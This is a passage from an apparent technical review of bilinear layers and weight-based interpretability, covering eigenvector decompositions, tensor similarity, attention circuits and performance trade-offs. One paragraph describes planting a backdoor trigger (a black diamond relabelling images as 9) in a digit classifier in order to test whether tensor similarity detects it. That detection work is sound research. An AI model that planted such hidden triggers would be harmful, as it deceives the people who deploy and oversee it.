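where i now counts outputs, and j and k both count entries of x. For a fixed i, these weights form the matrix Bᵢ = w₁w₂ᵀ, where w₁ and w₂ are the i-th rows of W₁ and W₂ written as columns. The output is the quadratic form xᵀBᵢx. The output matrix P only adds up such matrices with different weights, so each final output is a quadratic form too.

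Take w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1). Then

Bᵢ = [1 −1; 1 −1],

and the output is x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂². The raw matrix has two cross terms that seem to describe an interaction between x₁ and x₂, but they cancel, leaving x₁² − x₂².

The same cancellation happens for any square matrix Bᵢ, which is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Bᵢ + Bᵢᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(Bᵢ − Bᵢᵀ). As noted in the first section, only the sum of the entries at (j, k) and (k, j) affects a quadratic form. This sum is always zero in the antisymmetric part, so that part contributes nothing to the output. The symmetric part in the example is [1 0; 0 −1]. Swapping w₁ and w₂, or doubling one and halving the other, leaves it unchanged. Two such layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices agree for every output.

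By the spectral theorem, a symmetric matrix Q of real numbers has real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ and eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1 at right angles to each other. In terms of these vectors, the output has no cross terms:

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)².

In the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. A single product unit has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, ½(w₁ · w₂ ± |w₁||w₂|). An output that combines many units can have as many non-zero eigenvalues as x has entries.

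Keeping only the k largest eigenvalues by absolute value gives the rank-k matrix closest to Q. This does not guarantee the closest outputs, because those also depend on the inputs. For example, a term with eigenvalue 0.1 contributes 10 when vᵢ · x is 10, while a term with eigenvalue 1 contributes only 1 when vᵢ · x is 1.

### Sharkey's argument about modifiers

Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using this algebra to study language models. An earlier mathematical framework described attention-only transformers. It left out feedforward layers, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, because their activation functions made them intractable.

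Sharkey's argument starts by writing any elementwise activation σ as a multiplication:

σ(Wx) = m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x)ᵢ = σ((Wx)ᵢ)/(Wx)ᵢ

wherever the denominator is not zero. He calls m(x) the modifier, because it changes the output of an otherwise linear layer. For ReLU, it is 1 where an entry of Wx is positive and 0 where it is negative. Sharkey objects that this explains nothing, because the formula for m(x) already contains the layer's output, so one has to run the layer to find it. In a bilinear layer the modifier is simply W₁x, a linear function of the input.

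Finding W₁x for a particular input also means doing the layer's arithmetic, so the advantage of a linear modifier lies elsewhere. If the input is a sum of features (directions that stand for something meaningful), each feature adds its own fixed contribution to W₁x, whatever the other features are. The output then becomes a sum over pairs. For x = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a feature and aᵢ its strength, output o is

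Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼ dᵢᵀBₒdⱼ.

The output of a bilinear unit without biases depends only on single features and pairs of features, so its output for three features together equals the sum of its outputs for the pairs minus the sum of its outputs for the single features. This calculation can fail for a ReLU unit. For example, if three features contribute 1, 1 and −1 to the unit's input, they produce outputs of 1, 1 and 0 alone and 2, 0 and 0 in pairs. The calculation gives 2 − 2 = 0, but the actual output is relu(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) attributes the entangled representations of ReLU networks to their piecewise linearity.

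Sharkey also derived an expression for a one-layer transformer with a bilinear feedforward layer. Each of the layer's two factors receives the token plus the output of every attention head, so with H heads the product expands into (H + 1)² terms, or 81 for eight heads. The expression treats the attention weights as given, but they come from a softmax, so the model as a whole is not a polynomial in its tokens.

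Sharkey's larger hope is that bilinear layers will help people understand superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If the number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons, nobody could list them all. But people can understand a computer program from its code without examining every possible run, and Sharkey suggests that understanding how a layer builds output features from a smaller set of simpler ones might likewise make a full list unnecessary. He calls this idea "more speculative" and leaves testing it to future work. The tensor formula and the sum over pairs are proved, but they don't imply that the pairs will be few or meaningful.

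### Reading digits from the weights

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms, Sharkey and colleagues (2024) applied the eigenvector method to trained networks. Their simplest model classified handwritten digits from MNIST using a linear embedding, one bilinear layer and a linear output layer. For each digit, they combined the tensor's matrices using that digit's output weights, took the symmetric part and computed its eigenvectors. They then displayed each eigenvector as an image using the embedding weights.

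Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The leading eigenvectors often looked like parts of the digit. For the digit 5, the first two eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues responded to the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two responded to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvalues count as evidence against a digit, and their eigenvectors were harder to interpret. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors picked out edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

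Without regularization, the images were unclear because the eigenvectors placed large weights on rarely used pixels near the border, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the inputs during training removed most of these patterns. The leading eigenvectors were fairly stable, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs (1 means the same direction).

An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), tested how accurate an MNIST digit classifier remains when most of its eigenvectors are removed. Keeping ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This shows that the classifier is simple, but MNIST is an easy test that even linear models can largely solve.

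Pearce and colleagues ran a more demanding check on a task with a known answer. A public challenge had asked researchers to find the hidden rule behind a digit classifier's labels. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A bilinear network trained on the same task had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target picture. One vector covers both cases because (v · x)² is the same for x and −x. The task therefore suits a quadratic layer unusually well, although the network also needed biases to learn a sensible threshold. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which earlier researchers had reverse-engineered with the help of the dataset.

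Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to build, from the weights alone, faint patterns that could be added to an image to make the network misclassify it as a chosen digit. These patterns worked better than versions with shuffled pixels, which is evidence that the eigenvectors matter to the computation.

Eigenvectors for one output are at right angles, but those for different outputs can overlap. For example, the output x₁² − x₂² has eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), while x₁x₂ has (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and no choice of axes removes the cross terms from both. Ten digits with 512 eigenvectors each give 5,120 directions in a 512-dimensional space, so an image aligned with an eigenvector for 3 may also activate some for 8. Pearce and colleagues reduced this overlap by computing patterns that each activated one of the leading eigenvectors but not the others.

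Requiring right angles can also distort the features of a single output. Suppose a layer adds the squared responses to two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its leading eigenvector, (2, 1)/√5, blends the two features and has eigenvalue 1.6. The other is (1, −2)/√5, with eigenvalue 0.4. Both descriptions give the same output for every x, so we cannot tell from the layer's weights which one contains the meaningful features. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a single eigenvector may mix several meanings. In a small language model examined in *Weight-based Decomposition*, the leading eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to", which can precede any verb, and to putting on clothes, as in "swimsuit".

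### Features in language models

The outputs of a middle layer in a deep language model have no obvious labels like the ten digits, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations and describes each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. They analyzed three models with bilinear feedforward layers. One had 6 layers and about 33 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. The other two had 162 million and 335 million parameters and were trained on web text.

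With 2,048 input features, as in the dictionaries for the smallest model, one output feature depends on up to 2,098,176 pairs, including each feature paired with itself. Eigenvectors compress this list. Pearce and colleagues approximated each output feature using only its leading eigenvectors. The correlation between the approximation and the feature's true activation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and was above 0.75 for most features with two.

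These figures show substantial structure, but a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variance, and 0.75 for about 56%. The calculation included only inputs that activated the feature, so it did not test whether the approximation stays low when the feature is off. Pearce and colleagues chose these inputs because they regarded the weaker activations as mostly noise, and they reported that correlations for inactive features were generally lower.

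The result also depends on how long the autoencoder has trained. In the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered its reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. The eigenvectors come from the model's weights, but the output directions come from data, so two autoencoders with similar reconstruction error can give very different impressions of how simple a layer is.

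Pearce and colleagues describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. An output feature becomes active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. In the weights, the feature depends strongly on pairs that combine a negation feature with a feature promoting negative words, while either kind alone has little effect. Its two largest eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are nearly opposite, as one would expect for a product from the difference-of-squares identity in the first section. The two squares cancel when either the negation or the negative sentiment is absent. Together, the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

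Later work has made the dictionary quadratic. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) describes an autoencoder in which each feature is a product of two weighted sums of x. The autoencoder reconstructs all the products xⱼxₖ instead of x. Such features can describe curved shapes. For example, x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle, which no single linear feature can achieve. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) groups these products automatically into low-dimensional shapes, whose geometry follows from the autoencoder's weights. An autoencoder needs only a network's activations, so the network does not have to be bilinear. The autoencoder's features still depend on its training data.

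### Several bilinear layers

Each added bilinear layer doubles the degree. If the first layer outputs x₁² − x₂² and x₁x₂, the second can multiply them to get x₁³x₂ − x₁x₂³, which has degree 4. With L layers the degree reaches 2ᴸ, or 4,096 for twelve layers. Appending a constant 1 to each layer's input, which acts as a bias, also allows lower-degree terms. At width 512, even two layers without biases give each output about 2.9 billion possible coefficients.

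One way to avoid writing out this polynomial is to work backward from the output. *Weight-based Decomposition* treats each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first, which gives the first layer a set of eigenvectors for each direction. For a digit classifier of width 300, this produces 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit with two layers and 27 million with three. In a two-layer classifier, the second layer typically had only one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue per digit, so most of its eigenvectors could be ignored, along with the first-layer eigenvectors derived from them. Even so, the method probably won't scale to large models without improvements, according to the paper.

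*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for analyzing all the layers together without listing every branch. Working from the input up, it rewrites each layer so that its outputs are independent directions of equal scale, and moves the remainder into the next layer. It then ranks the directions between each pair of layers by how much they contribute to the whole network's tensor, and removes the lowest-ranked ones. For a network with L layers of width h, the computation grows in proportion to L · h⁴.

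They applied it to a three-layer network that classified photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy, compared with 23% for a linear model. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy. When they decomposed each layer separately, each stage appeared to use between 83 and 229 dimensions, but the estimate fell to between 2 and 13 with the new algorithm, which takes the whole network into account.

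The remaining network was also simpler than its degree would suggest. In the first two layers, products with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Such products are linear in the other factor, so these layers were mostly linear, and the last layer's eigenvectors could be traced back to recognizable digits. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the early layers being mostly linear. Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may contain interactions across several layers that are harder to interpret.

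Tensors can also describe ordinary transformers. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts bilinear layers with TensorLens, which represents a whole transformer as one fourth-order tensor. That tensor depends on the input, so each text requires a new one, whereas a bilinear layer's tensor stays fixed after training.

### Comparing two networks by their functions

A fixed tensor makes it possible to compare functions directly. In the earlier example, the matrices [1 −1; 1 −1] and [1 0; 0 −1] describe the same output, but the cosine similarity of their entries is only 0.71. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* proposes a measure called tensor similarity, which is 1 only if two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. It equals the similarity of their outputs averaged over random Gaussian inputs, but the calculation uses only the weights. For two quadratic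 forms with symmetric matrices Q and R, the average product of the outputs is

2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For deeper networks, a layer-by-layer calculation avoids building the full tensor.

One test involved a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger activates. Partway through training a one-layer bilinear classifier of house numbers, the researchers began adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labeling those images 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The researchers compared saved versions of the network from before and after this change. The table shows how clearly each measure separated the two groups, with higher numbers for clearer separation.

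| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Similarity of outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and located it in the right output. Only testing with the trigger itself gave a clearer signal, and that requires knowing the trigger. However, the method compared the network with earlier versions of itself, so it would not reveal a backdoor without a clean version for comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that they showed detection more thoroughly than attribution to particular components. Random Gaussian inputs weight all directions equally, including many that real images never use, so harmless changes can also lower the similarity score.

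### The cost in performance

Few developers would accept bilinear layers for the sake of easier analysis if they performed much worse than ordinary ones. Most comparisons so far are small. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) tested bilinear layers alongside several kinds of gated layer. Dooms and colleagues compared stacks of bilinear layers with ReLU networks of the same depth.

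| Test | Bilinear | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories, 6 layers, loss (Pearce and colleagues) | 1.337 | ReGLU 1.332, SwiGLU 1.321 |
| Children's stories, 4 layers, loss (Abohwo and Mosen) | 1.907 | ReGLU 1.902, SwiGLU 1.904 |
| Pictures of clothing, 2 layers, accuracy (Abohwo and Mosen) | 84.6% | ReGLU 84.2%, SwiGLU 86.8% |
| House numbers, 1 layer, accuracy (Dooms and colleagues) | 83.8% | ReLU 85.7% |
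| House numbers, 4 layers, accuracy (Dooms and colleagues) | 86.5% | ReLU 88.0% |

In the first test, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data. Bilinear layers ran slightly faster, so the difference almost disappeared when Pearce and colleagues gave each model the same training time. They add that a more efficient implementation of the other layers could change this result. On house numbers, the bilinear networks were 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than the ReLU networks at every depth tested, although the paper's abstract describes their accuracy as equal.

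Abohwo and Mosen tried to recover the lost performance with an activation function that stays close to linear for small inputs and shrinks large ones. A layer with this function reached 86.2% on the clothing pictures. Its most important eigenvectors, computed as if it were bilinear, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a true bilinear layer. But the eigenvectors no longer add up to the layer's exact output. With the paper's settings, a gate input of 4 becomes about 1.33, so the bilinear formula would give three times the unit's true output.

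Another option is to convert an existing model. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters that uses SwiGLU, and replaced its gate function with aσ(βa). At β = 1 this is the original function, and at β = 0 it is a/2, which makes the layer bilinear. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of text and trained for another 280 million, a small fraction of the 3 trillion tokens used in the original training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its gates and trained on the same text, or about 5% higher perplexity. The gap was still shrinking, and they had tried only one schedule.

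The models in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, described in the previous section, also use products in attention. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference, so nearly all of the small amount of extra training data these models needed was due to the attention layers. The post compares only one model of each kind, so a small difference could be random variation between training runs.

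## What the cases share and whether bilinear layers are specially interpretable

The five cases fit the bilinear form to different degrees.

| Case | Two signals | Tensor form | Nonlinearity before the product | Normalization after it | Does a finite tensor describe it exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork, both networks affine | context and input | full | none | none | yes |
| FiLM | context and features | diagonal | usually, in the network that encodes the context | none | only in the features and the encoded context |
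| Gates (LSTM, GLU, SwiGLU) | gate and gated signal | diagonal or low-rank | sigmoid or SiLU | none | no |
| Attention | query token and key token | low-rank, one output | none in the score | softmax | the score yes, the layer no |
| Bilinear layer | the same vector twice | low-rank | none | none | yes |

The affine hypernetwork and the bilinear layer fit the multiplicative form exactly. Attention fits it apart from the softmax, and FiLM fits it once a network has encoded the context. Most gates fit only in that they multiply two computed vectors. The table treats each operation on its own, but a transformer usually applies layer normalization first, so even a bilinear layer fits exactly only as a function of the normalized token.

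### A definition loose enough to include everything

Jayakumar and colleagues define multiplicative interactions more broadly than the strict form. They include affine layers whose weights come from an arbitrary neural network, because that network can be treated as an embedding of the context. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe multiplicative interactions as a restricted class of hypernetworks. Whether hypernetworks contain multiplicative interactions or the reverse depends on whether nonlinear embeddings are allowed.

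If they do count, then ReLU is multiplicative too, since relu(a) is a times a switch that is 1 when a is positive and 0 otherwise. GELU and Swish already have this form, as aΦ(a) and aσ(a). When the context and the input are the same vector, every function qualifies. Take any function f with f(0) = 0 and let x generate the matrix

M(x) = f(x)xᵀ / (xᵀx).

Then M(x)x = f(x) for every x except zero, where both sides should be zero. If x also generates a bias, f(0) need not be zero.

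Theorem 1 proves that multiplicative layers add functions no ReLU network can represent, but it holds only under the strict definition. The loose definition counts a ReLU network as multiplicative, even though such a network cannot represent x². The theorem therefore does not support claims about everything the loose definition covers.

Chrysos and colleagues use a similarly broad formula, f₁(x) + f₂(x) ⊙ f₃(x), for designs they call quadratic polynomials. These include GLUs and highway networks, an early design whose gates mix each layer's input with its output. If f₃ contains a sigmoid, the result is not a polynomial. If f₁ is unrestricted, any layer fits the formula when f₂ is zero.

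The objection is weaker when the two signals are separate. If z is a question and x an image, for example, requiring the layer to be linear in x for each fixed z still rules out many designs, including an MLP that receives both signals as one long vector. But if z = x, fixing one signal fixes the other, so the requirement rules out nothing.

The claim has real content when the embeddings are linear, because a limited number of measurements then determines the whole function. A multiplicative layer with an m-entry context z and an n-entry input x has (m + 1)(n + 1) coefficients per output. Running the layer on every pair in which z and x are each either zero or a one-hot vector determines all the coefficients. When z and x have two entries each, nine runs determine the output for every possible pair. For a bilinear layer of width 512 without biases, 131,328 runs are enough. No fixed list of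 runs is enough for an unrestricted embedding, because its values between the tested points can be anything.

### Attention scores read from the weights

Attention scores can also be written exactly using a tensor, so if an exact tensor were enough to make a layer interpretable, attention scores would qualify too. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzed attention scores from the weights of small attention-only transformers, two years before Sharkey proposed bilinear layers for interpretability.

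In a one-layer model of this kind, an embedding matrix E turns each token into a vector, and an unembedding matrix U turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. Substituting the embeddings into the attention score gives

EᵀW_QᵀW_K E,

a matrix with one entry for each pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Entry (i, j) is the score when i is the query and j the key. A second matrix, UW_O W_V E, where W_O is the head's output matrix, holds the effect of each attended token on each possible next token. Together, the two matrices describe what a head does with three tokens: an earlier one, the current one and the predicted one. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current word is "in", a head may make "mind" more likely.

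Elhage and colleagues searched these matrices for large entries and found that most heads in one-layer models devoted much of their capacity to copying earlier tokens. Some heads partly specialized in names that the tokenizer splits. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but otherwise becomes "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", these heads attend to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph".

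The factored form also forces certain mistakes. One matrix links the earlier token to the current one, and the other links the earlier token to the prediction, so no entry in either matrix depends on all three tokens. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such cases in the weights.

They used the same algebra to explain induction heads in a two-layer model. These heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head attends to B and predicts that B will come next. It can find B because a head in the first layer has copied information about the previous token into each token's vector. The key for B therefore contains information about A and matches the query from the later A.

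If this explanation is right, the query-key matrix connecting the two heads should give high scores to matching tokens. Its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as expected of a matching matrix, and the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the discovery did not come from the weights alone, because the researchers also looked at attention patterns on text. They later corrected a software error in their measure of how strongly the heads were connected. The corrected measure still showed the connection to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

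Positive eigenvalues are harder to interpret here than in a bilinear layer, because these matrices need not be symmetric. For example, the matrix

[−1 3; −2 4]

has eigenvalues 1 and 2. If it described how tokens affect predictions, positive eigenvalues would suggest copying, but the −1 on the diagonal means that the first token makes itself less likely. Elhage and colleagues warn that such cases are possible. A symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues always has a positive diagonal, so it cannot mislead in this way.

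Singular value decomposition, which works for any matrix, is the natural replacement for eigenvectors when the two signals differ. It writes an attention score as

x_qᵀCx_k = Σᵣ σᵣ(uᵣ · x_q)(vᵣ · x_k),

with one set of perpendicular directions for the query, another for the key, and a non-negative strength σᵣ for each pair. A head of width 64 needs at most 64 terms. The same decomposition works for each output of an affine hypernetwork, with one set of directions for the context and one for the input. Bilinear layers are thus not unusual in having an exact tensor or in allowing a decomposition into a short list of directions.

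### What softmax and layer normalization cost

Softmax makes attention scores harder to use, because only the differences between scores for the same query matter. Scores of 0 and 1 give weights of 0.269 and 0.731, and so do scores of 5 and 6. The function that a softmax head computes therefore doesn't determine its scores. The largest entry in a query-key matrix may also have little effect if the other entries in its row are almost as large. Elhage and colleagues note that entries for different queries are not comparable and that there is no clear right way to normalize them.

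Elhage and colleagues avoid the nonlinearity of softmax by freezing the attention pattern. They run the model on a text, record the attention weights and treat them as constants. If layer normalization is ignored, the output of an attention-only model is then a linear function of the tokens. But the recorded attention weights depend on the text, so the analysis is no longer based purely on the model's weights. It also explains what information each head moves, but not why the head attended where it did.

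Layer normalization causes a different problem because it divides each token's vector by its standard deviation, which varies from token to token. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be merged into the next weight matrix, along with the learned scales and shifts. In the first layer of these models, the inputs are fixed token embeddings, so one can normalize every embedding in advance and the score stays exact. In later layers, the standard deviations are not known in advance, and they can change which token a head scores highest. For example, if two keys would score 3 and 2 without the division, and their standard deviations are 2 and 1, the scores become 1.5 and 2, and the order reverses.

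A bilinear layer loses less. If normalization multiplies x by s, each output becomes

(sx)ᵀQ(sx) = s²xᵀQx.

Scaling the input to a bilinear layer without biases multiplies every output by the same positive factor, so the outputs keep their proportions. A ReLU layer without biases also has this property, because relu(sa) = s · relu(a) for positive s. SwiGLU does not, because halving a gate's input multiplies the gate by 0.45 if that input was 4 but by 0.70 if it was −1, which changes the proportions between units.

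Even for a bilinear layer, the common factor varies between tokens. The network adds the layer's output to the sum of all earlier outputs, so the layer's contribution relative to the others depends on the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to compare paths through different layers.

### The missing feedforward layers

The best argument for bilinear layers is that they lack the activation function that makes it hard to trace a computation through the network. Elhage and colleagues could trace the effect of tokens on a neuron's input by multiplying matrices. For neurons in the last layer, they could also trace the effect of the neuron's output on the prediction. The activation function between these two steps blocked the analysis.

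They considered the omission of feedforward layers a major weakness. Because many attention heads interact with these layers, they could analyze less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters. They thought the clearest way forward was to find neurons that made sense individually, but they had rarely managed to do so. Sharkey argued that a bilinear layer replaces the step that blocked this analysis with a sum over pairs of input features. Attention scores and affine hypernetworks do not solve this problem in an ordinary transformer.

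However, this advantage applies only to models with bilinear layers. To understand an existing SwiGLU model, an analyst must either convert its layers to bilinear ones, which changes the model, or use a method that works with the nonlinear gate.

### Five properties behind the claim

The case for bilinear layers combines several properties, and most of them also occur elsewhere.

| Property | Affine hypernetwork | FiLM | SwiGLU | Attention | Bilinear layer |
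|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gate | yes | in the encoded context | no | score only | yes |
| Symmetry | no | no | no | no | yes |
| The function determines the tensor | yes | yes, given the encoding | no exact tensor | score only | yes, its symmetric part |
| Low rank | not guaranteed | guaranteed for each output | no exact tensor | guaranteed for the score | found in some trained networks |
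| Closure under composition | as polynomials, without activations | as polynomials, without activations | no | no | as polynomials |

Bilinear layers are interpretable mostly because their gate is linear. Without a linear gate, no finite tensor describes the layer exactly, so there is no exact tensor to decompose. Affine hypernetworks can also be described exactly by a finite tensor.

Only the bilinear layer is symmetric, because both of its factors come from the same vector and neither passes through a nonlinearity. SwiGLU also uses the same vector twice, but swapping its two projections changes the output. Symmetry allows one set of perpendicular directions instead of two, and the sign of each eigenvalue shows whether its direction can only raise or only lower the output. This is convenient, but the singular value decomposition provides much of the same information for the other exact cases.

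If x and z can vary independently, an affine hypernetwork's function determines every entry of its tensor. This is a slight advantage over a bilinear layer, whose function determines the tensor only once its antisymmetric part is removed. Both results require that the inputs can take all possible values. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data, then x₁² and x₁x₂ are equal too, and swapping one term for the other in the tensor doesn't change the output on any real input. A unique tensor describes what the layer would do on any input, including inputs that never occur, and its individual weights may reflect accidents of training.

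Low rank is a weaker argument for bilinear layers than it first appears. An attention head's design limits the rank of its score to the head's width, and each FiLM output has a matrix of rank at most 2. An output that combines many bilinear units can have full rank, so its low rank is an experimental result that depends on training. Pearce and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces the number of important eigenvalues. Their account of input noise is inconsistent, since they describe it as lowering the rank in the main text but report in an appendix that it increases the number of important eigenvectors.

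Closure means that stacking layers gives another function of the same general type. Stacking two bilinear layers gives a polynomial of higher degree, so an exact formula still exists. Chrysos and colleagues note that the number of coefficients in an unrestricted polynomial grows exponentially with its degree. They also report that designers often put activation functions between polynomial terms to stabilize training. These functions break closure, as does layer normalization between layers.

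Symmetry is therefore the only property unique to bilinear layers. Still, they are the only feedforward layer among these cases that combines a linear gate, a determined tensor and closure. This combination supports the claim that they are easier to analyze than SwiGLU layers, but not that they are interpretable in a way that other exact multiplicative layers are not.

### Reading gated layers that keep their nonlinearity

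Weights can also be informative in layers that have no exact tensor form. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined the feedforward layers of 12 language models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, all of which use SwiGLU or GEGLU. Each neuron has three weight vectors. Two read from the token, one for the gate and one for the gated signal, and the third is the direction the neuron adds to the token.

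Gerstner and Schütze compared these vectors by cosine similarity and treated values above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero. An enrichment neuron writes roughly the same direction it reads, so it strengthens something already present. A depletion neuron writes the opposite direction and weakens what it reads. They call the effect conditional if the gate reads an unrelated direction. For example, a neuron might strengthen the prediction "review" only when the model is predicting a verb.

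In all 12 models, the median cosine similarity between the signal vector and the output vector was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add detail to the model's representation of a concept, as a first step in recalling facts about it. The pattern is well supported because it comes directly from the weights of every model, but the explanation is less certain because cosine similarities don't measure how often a gate opens or how strong the signal is when it does.

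The sign of the gate complicates the classification. For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might read and write the direction r, with a signal of 2 along r. The table shows how much of r this neuron adds for three gate inputs, and how much a bilinear neuron with the same weights would add.

| Gate input | SwiGLU neuron | Bilinear neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.72 | 6 |
| −1 | −0.54 | −2 |
| −6 | −0.03 | −12 |

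At a gate input of −1, the SwiGLU neuron weakens r instead of strengthening it. Gerstner and Schütze stress this effect because researchers often treat Swish as ReLU and so overlook its negative values. But the reversal is small, since Swish never falls below about −0.28, whereas a bilinear neuron reverses at full strength whenever its gate input is negative. The gate and signal vectors of a bilinear neuron are also interchangeable, so neither is definitively the gate. The nonlinearity therefore makes single neurons easier to describe in some ways and harder in others.

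Gerstner and Schütze also find that many neurons have gate and signal vectors that are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, which they call double checking. This shows a limit of the method, because if two perpendicular directions can represent one concept, a neuron that writes in a direction perpendicular to those it reads may not be writing anything new. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) is a more recent attempt to read neuron weights, in terms of the model's vocabulary.

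A second approach, which Abohwo and Mosen took with their activation function, is to change the gate but keep the eigenvector method. The leading eigenvectors closely matched those of bilinear networks, but the similarity fell to as little as 0.5 for less important ones. This comparison shows that the two kinds of network learned similar weights, but Abohwo and Mosen did not report testing how well the eigenvectors predict the new layer's outputs.

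### When an exact formula is too large

An exact formula can still be too large to understand. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of the two matrices that describe an attention head has 2.5 billion entries. A head of width 64 builds each one from two matrices of 3.2 million entries each, so the expanded form is much larger than the weights. Elhage and colleagues compared their knowledge of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm was no longer mysterious, but it was far too large to keep in mind.

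They also point out that single entries can be misleading, as in any regression with correlated variables. For example, one head may have a weight of zero for a token only because another head already attends to that token and does the same job.

The problem is worse for bilinear layers. Expanding the direct path from tokens through one bilinear layer to predictions gives a number for every combination of two input tokens and a predicted token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 50,000³ = 125 trillion entries, and symmetry removes only about half of them. The direct path contains a single token at each position, so most of the input pairs matter only after attention brings information from other tokens into the layer.

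Sharkey assumes that people can understand linear maps of almost any size well enough, given time and attention to the largest coefficients. If they cannot, he argues, mechanistic interpretability would fail even for large linear regressions. Elhage and colleagues doubt that a formula alone is enough for understanding, and they looked for ways to summarize their matrices. The two positions are mathematically compatible, but they differ on whether removing the nonlinearity solves most of the problem or only makes it possible to start working on it.

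Summarizing the tensor requires choosing output directions, and in deep models Pearce and colleagues take these from sparse autoencoders, which depend on data. They also describe a method that needs no data, which rearranges the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, then applies a singular value decomposition. In their digit classifier, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical stroke, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. They did not find the results much easier to interpret than eigenvectors for each digit.

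An exact formula makes it possible to bound the effect of what a summary leaves out, and Pearce and colleagues suggest that one could prove limits on a layer's output from the weights that an explanation omits. For a single output, if λ is the largest absolute value among the omitted eigenvalues, the omitted terms change the output by at most λ|x|² for any input x, which a correlation measured on data cannot guarantee.

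However, this limit may be too loose to be useful. Suppose a normalized token has 512 entries whose squares average 1, so |x|² = 512. If the largest omitted eigenvalue is 0.05, the omitted terms can change the output by up to 25.6. An eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.62 would contribute about 317 if the token pointed exactly along it, but only about 0.62 on average for a token in a random direction, which is far less than the possible error of 25.6.

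Another way to reduce the size is to train networks in which most weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a method for explaining the remaining weights in feedforward layers one at a time. The method removes a weight, measures how much the model's predictions change at each position in a text, and gives the most affected passages to a language model, which proposes rules, written as short programs, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, the method runs the original network with the weight switched on only where the rule applies. The method needs no bilinear layer, but it explains each weight by its effects on text, so it is not strictly weight-based analysis.
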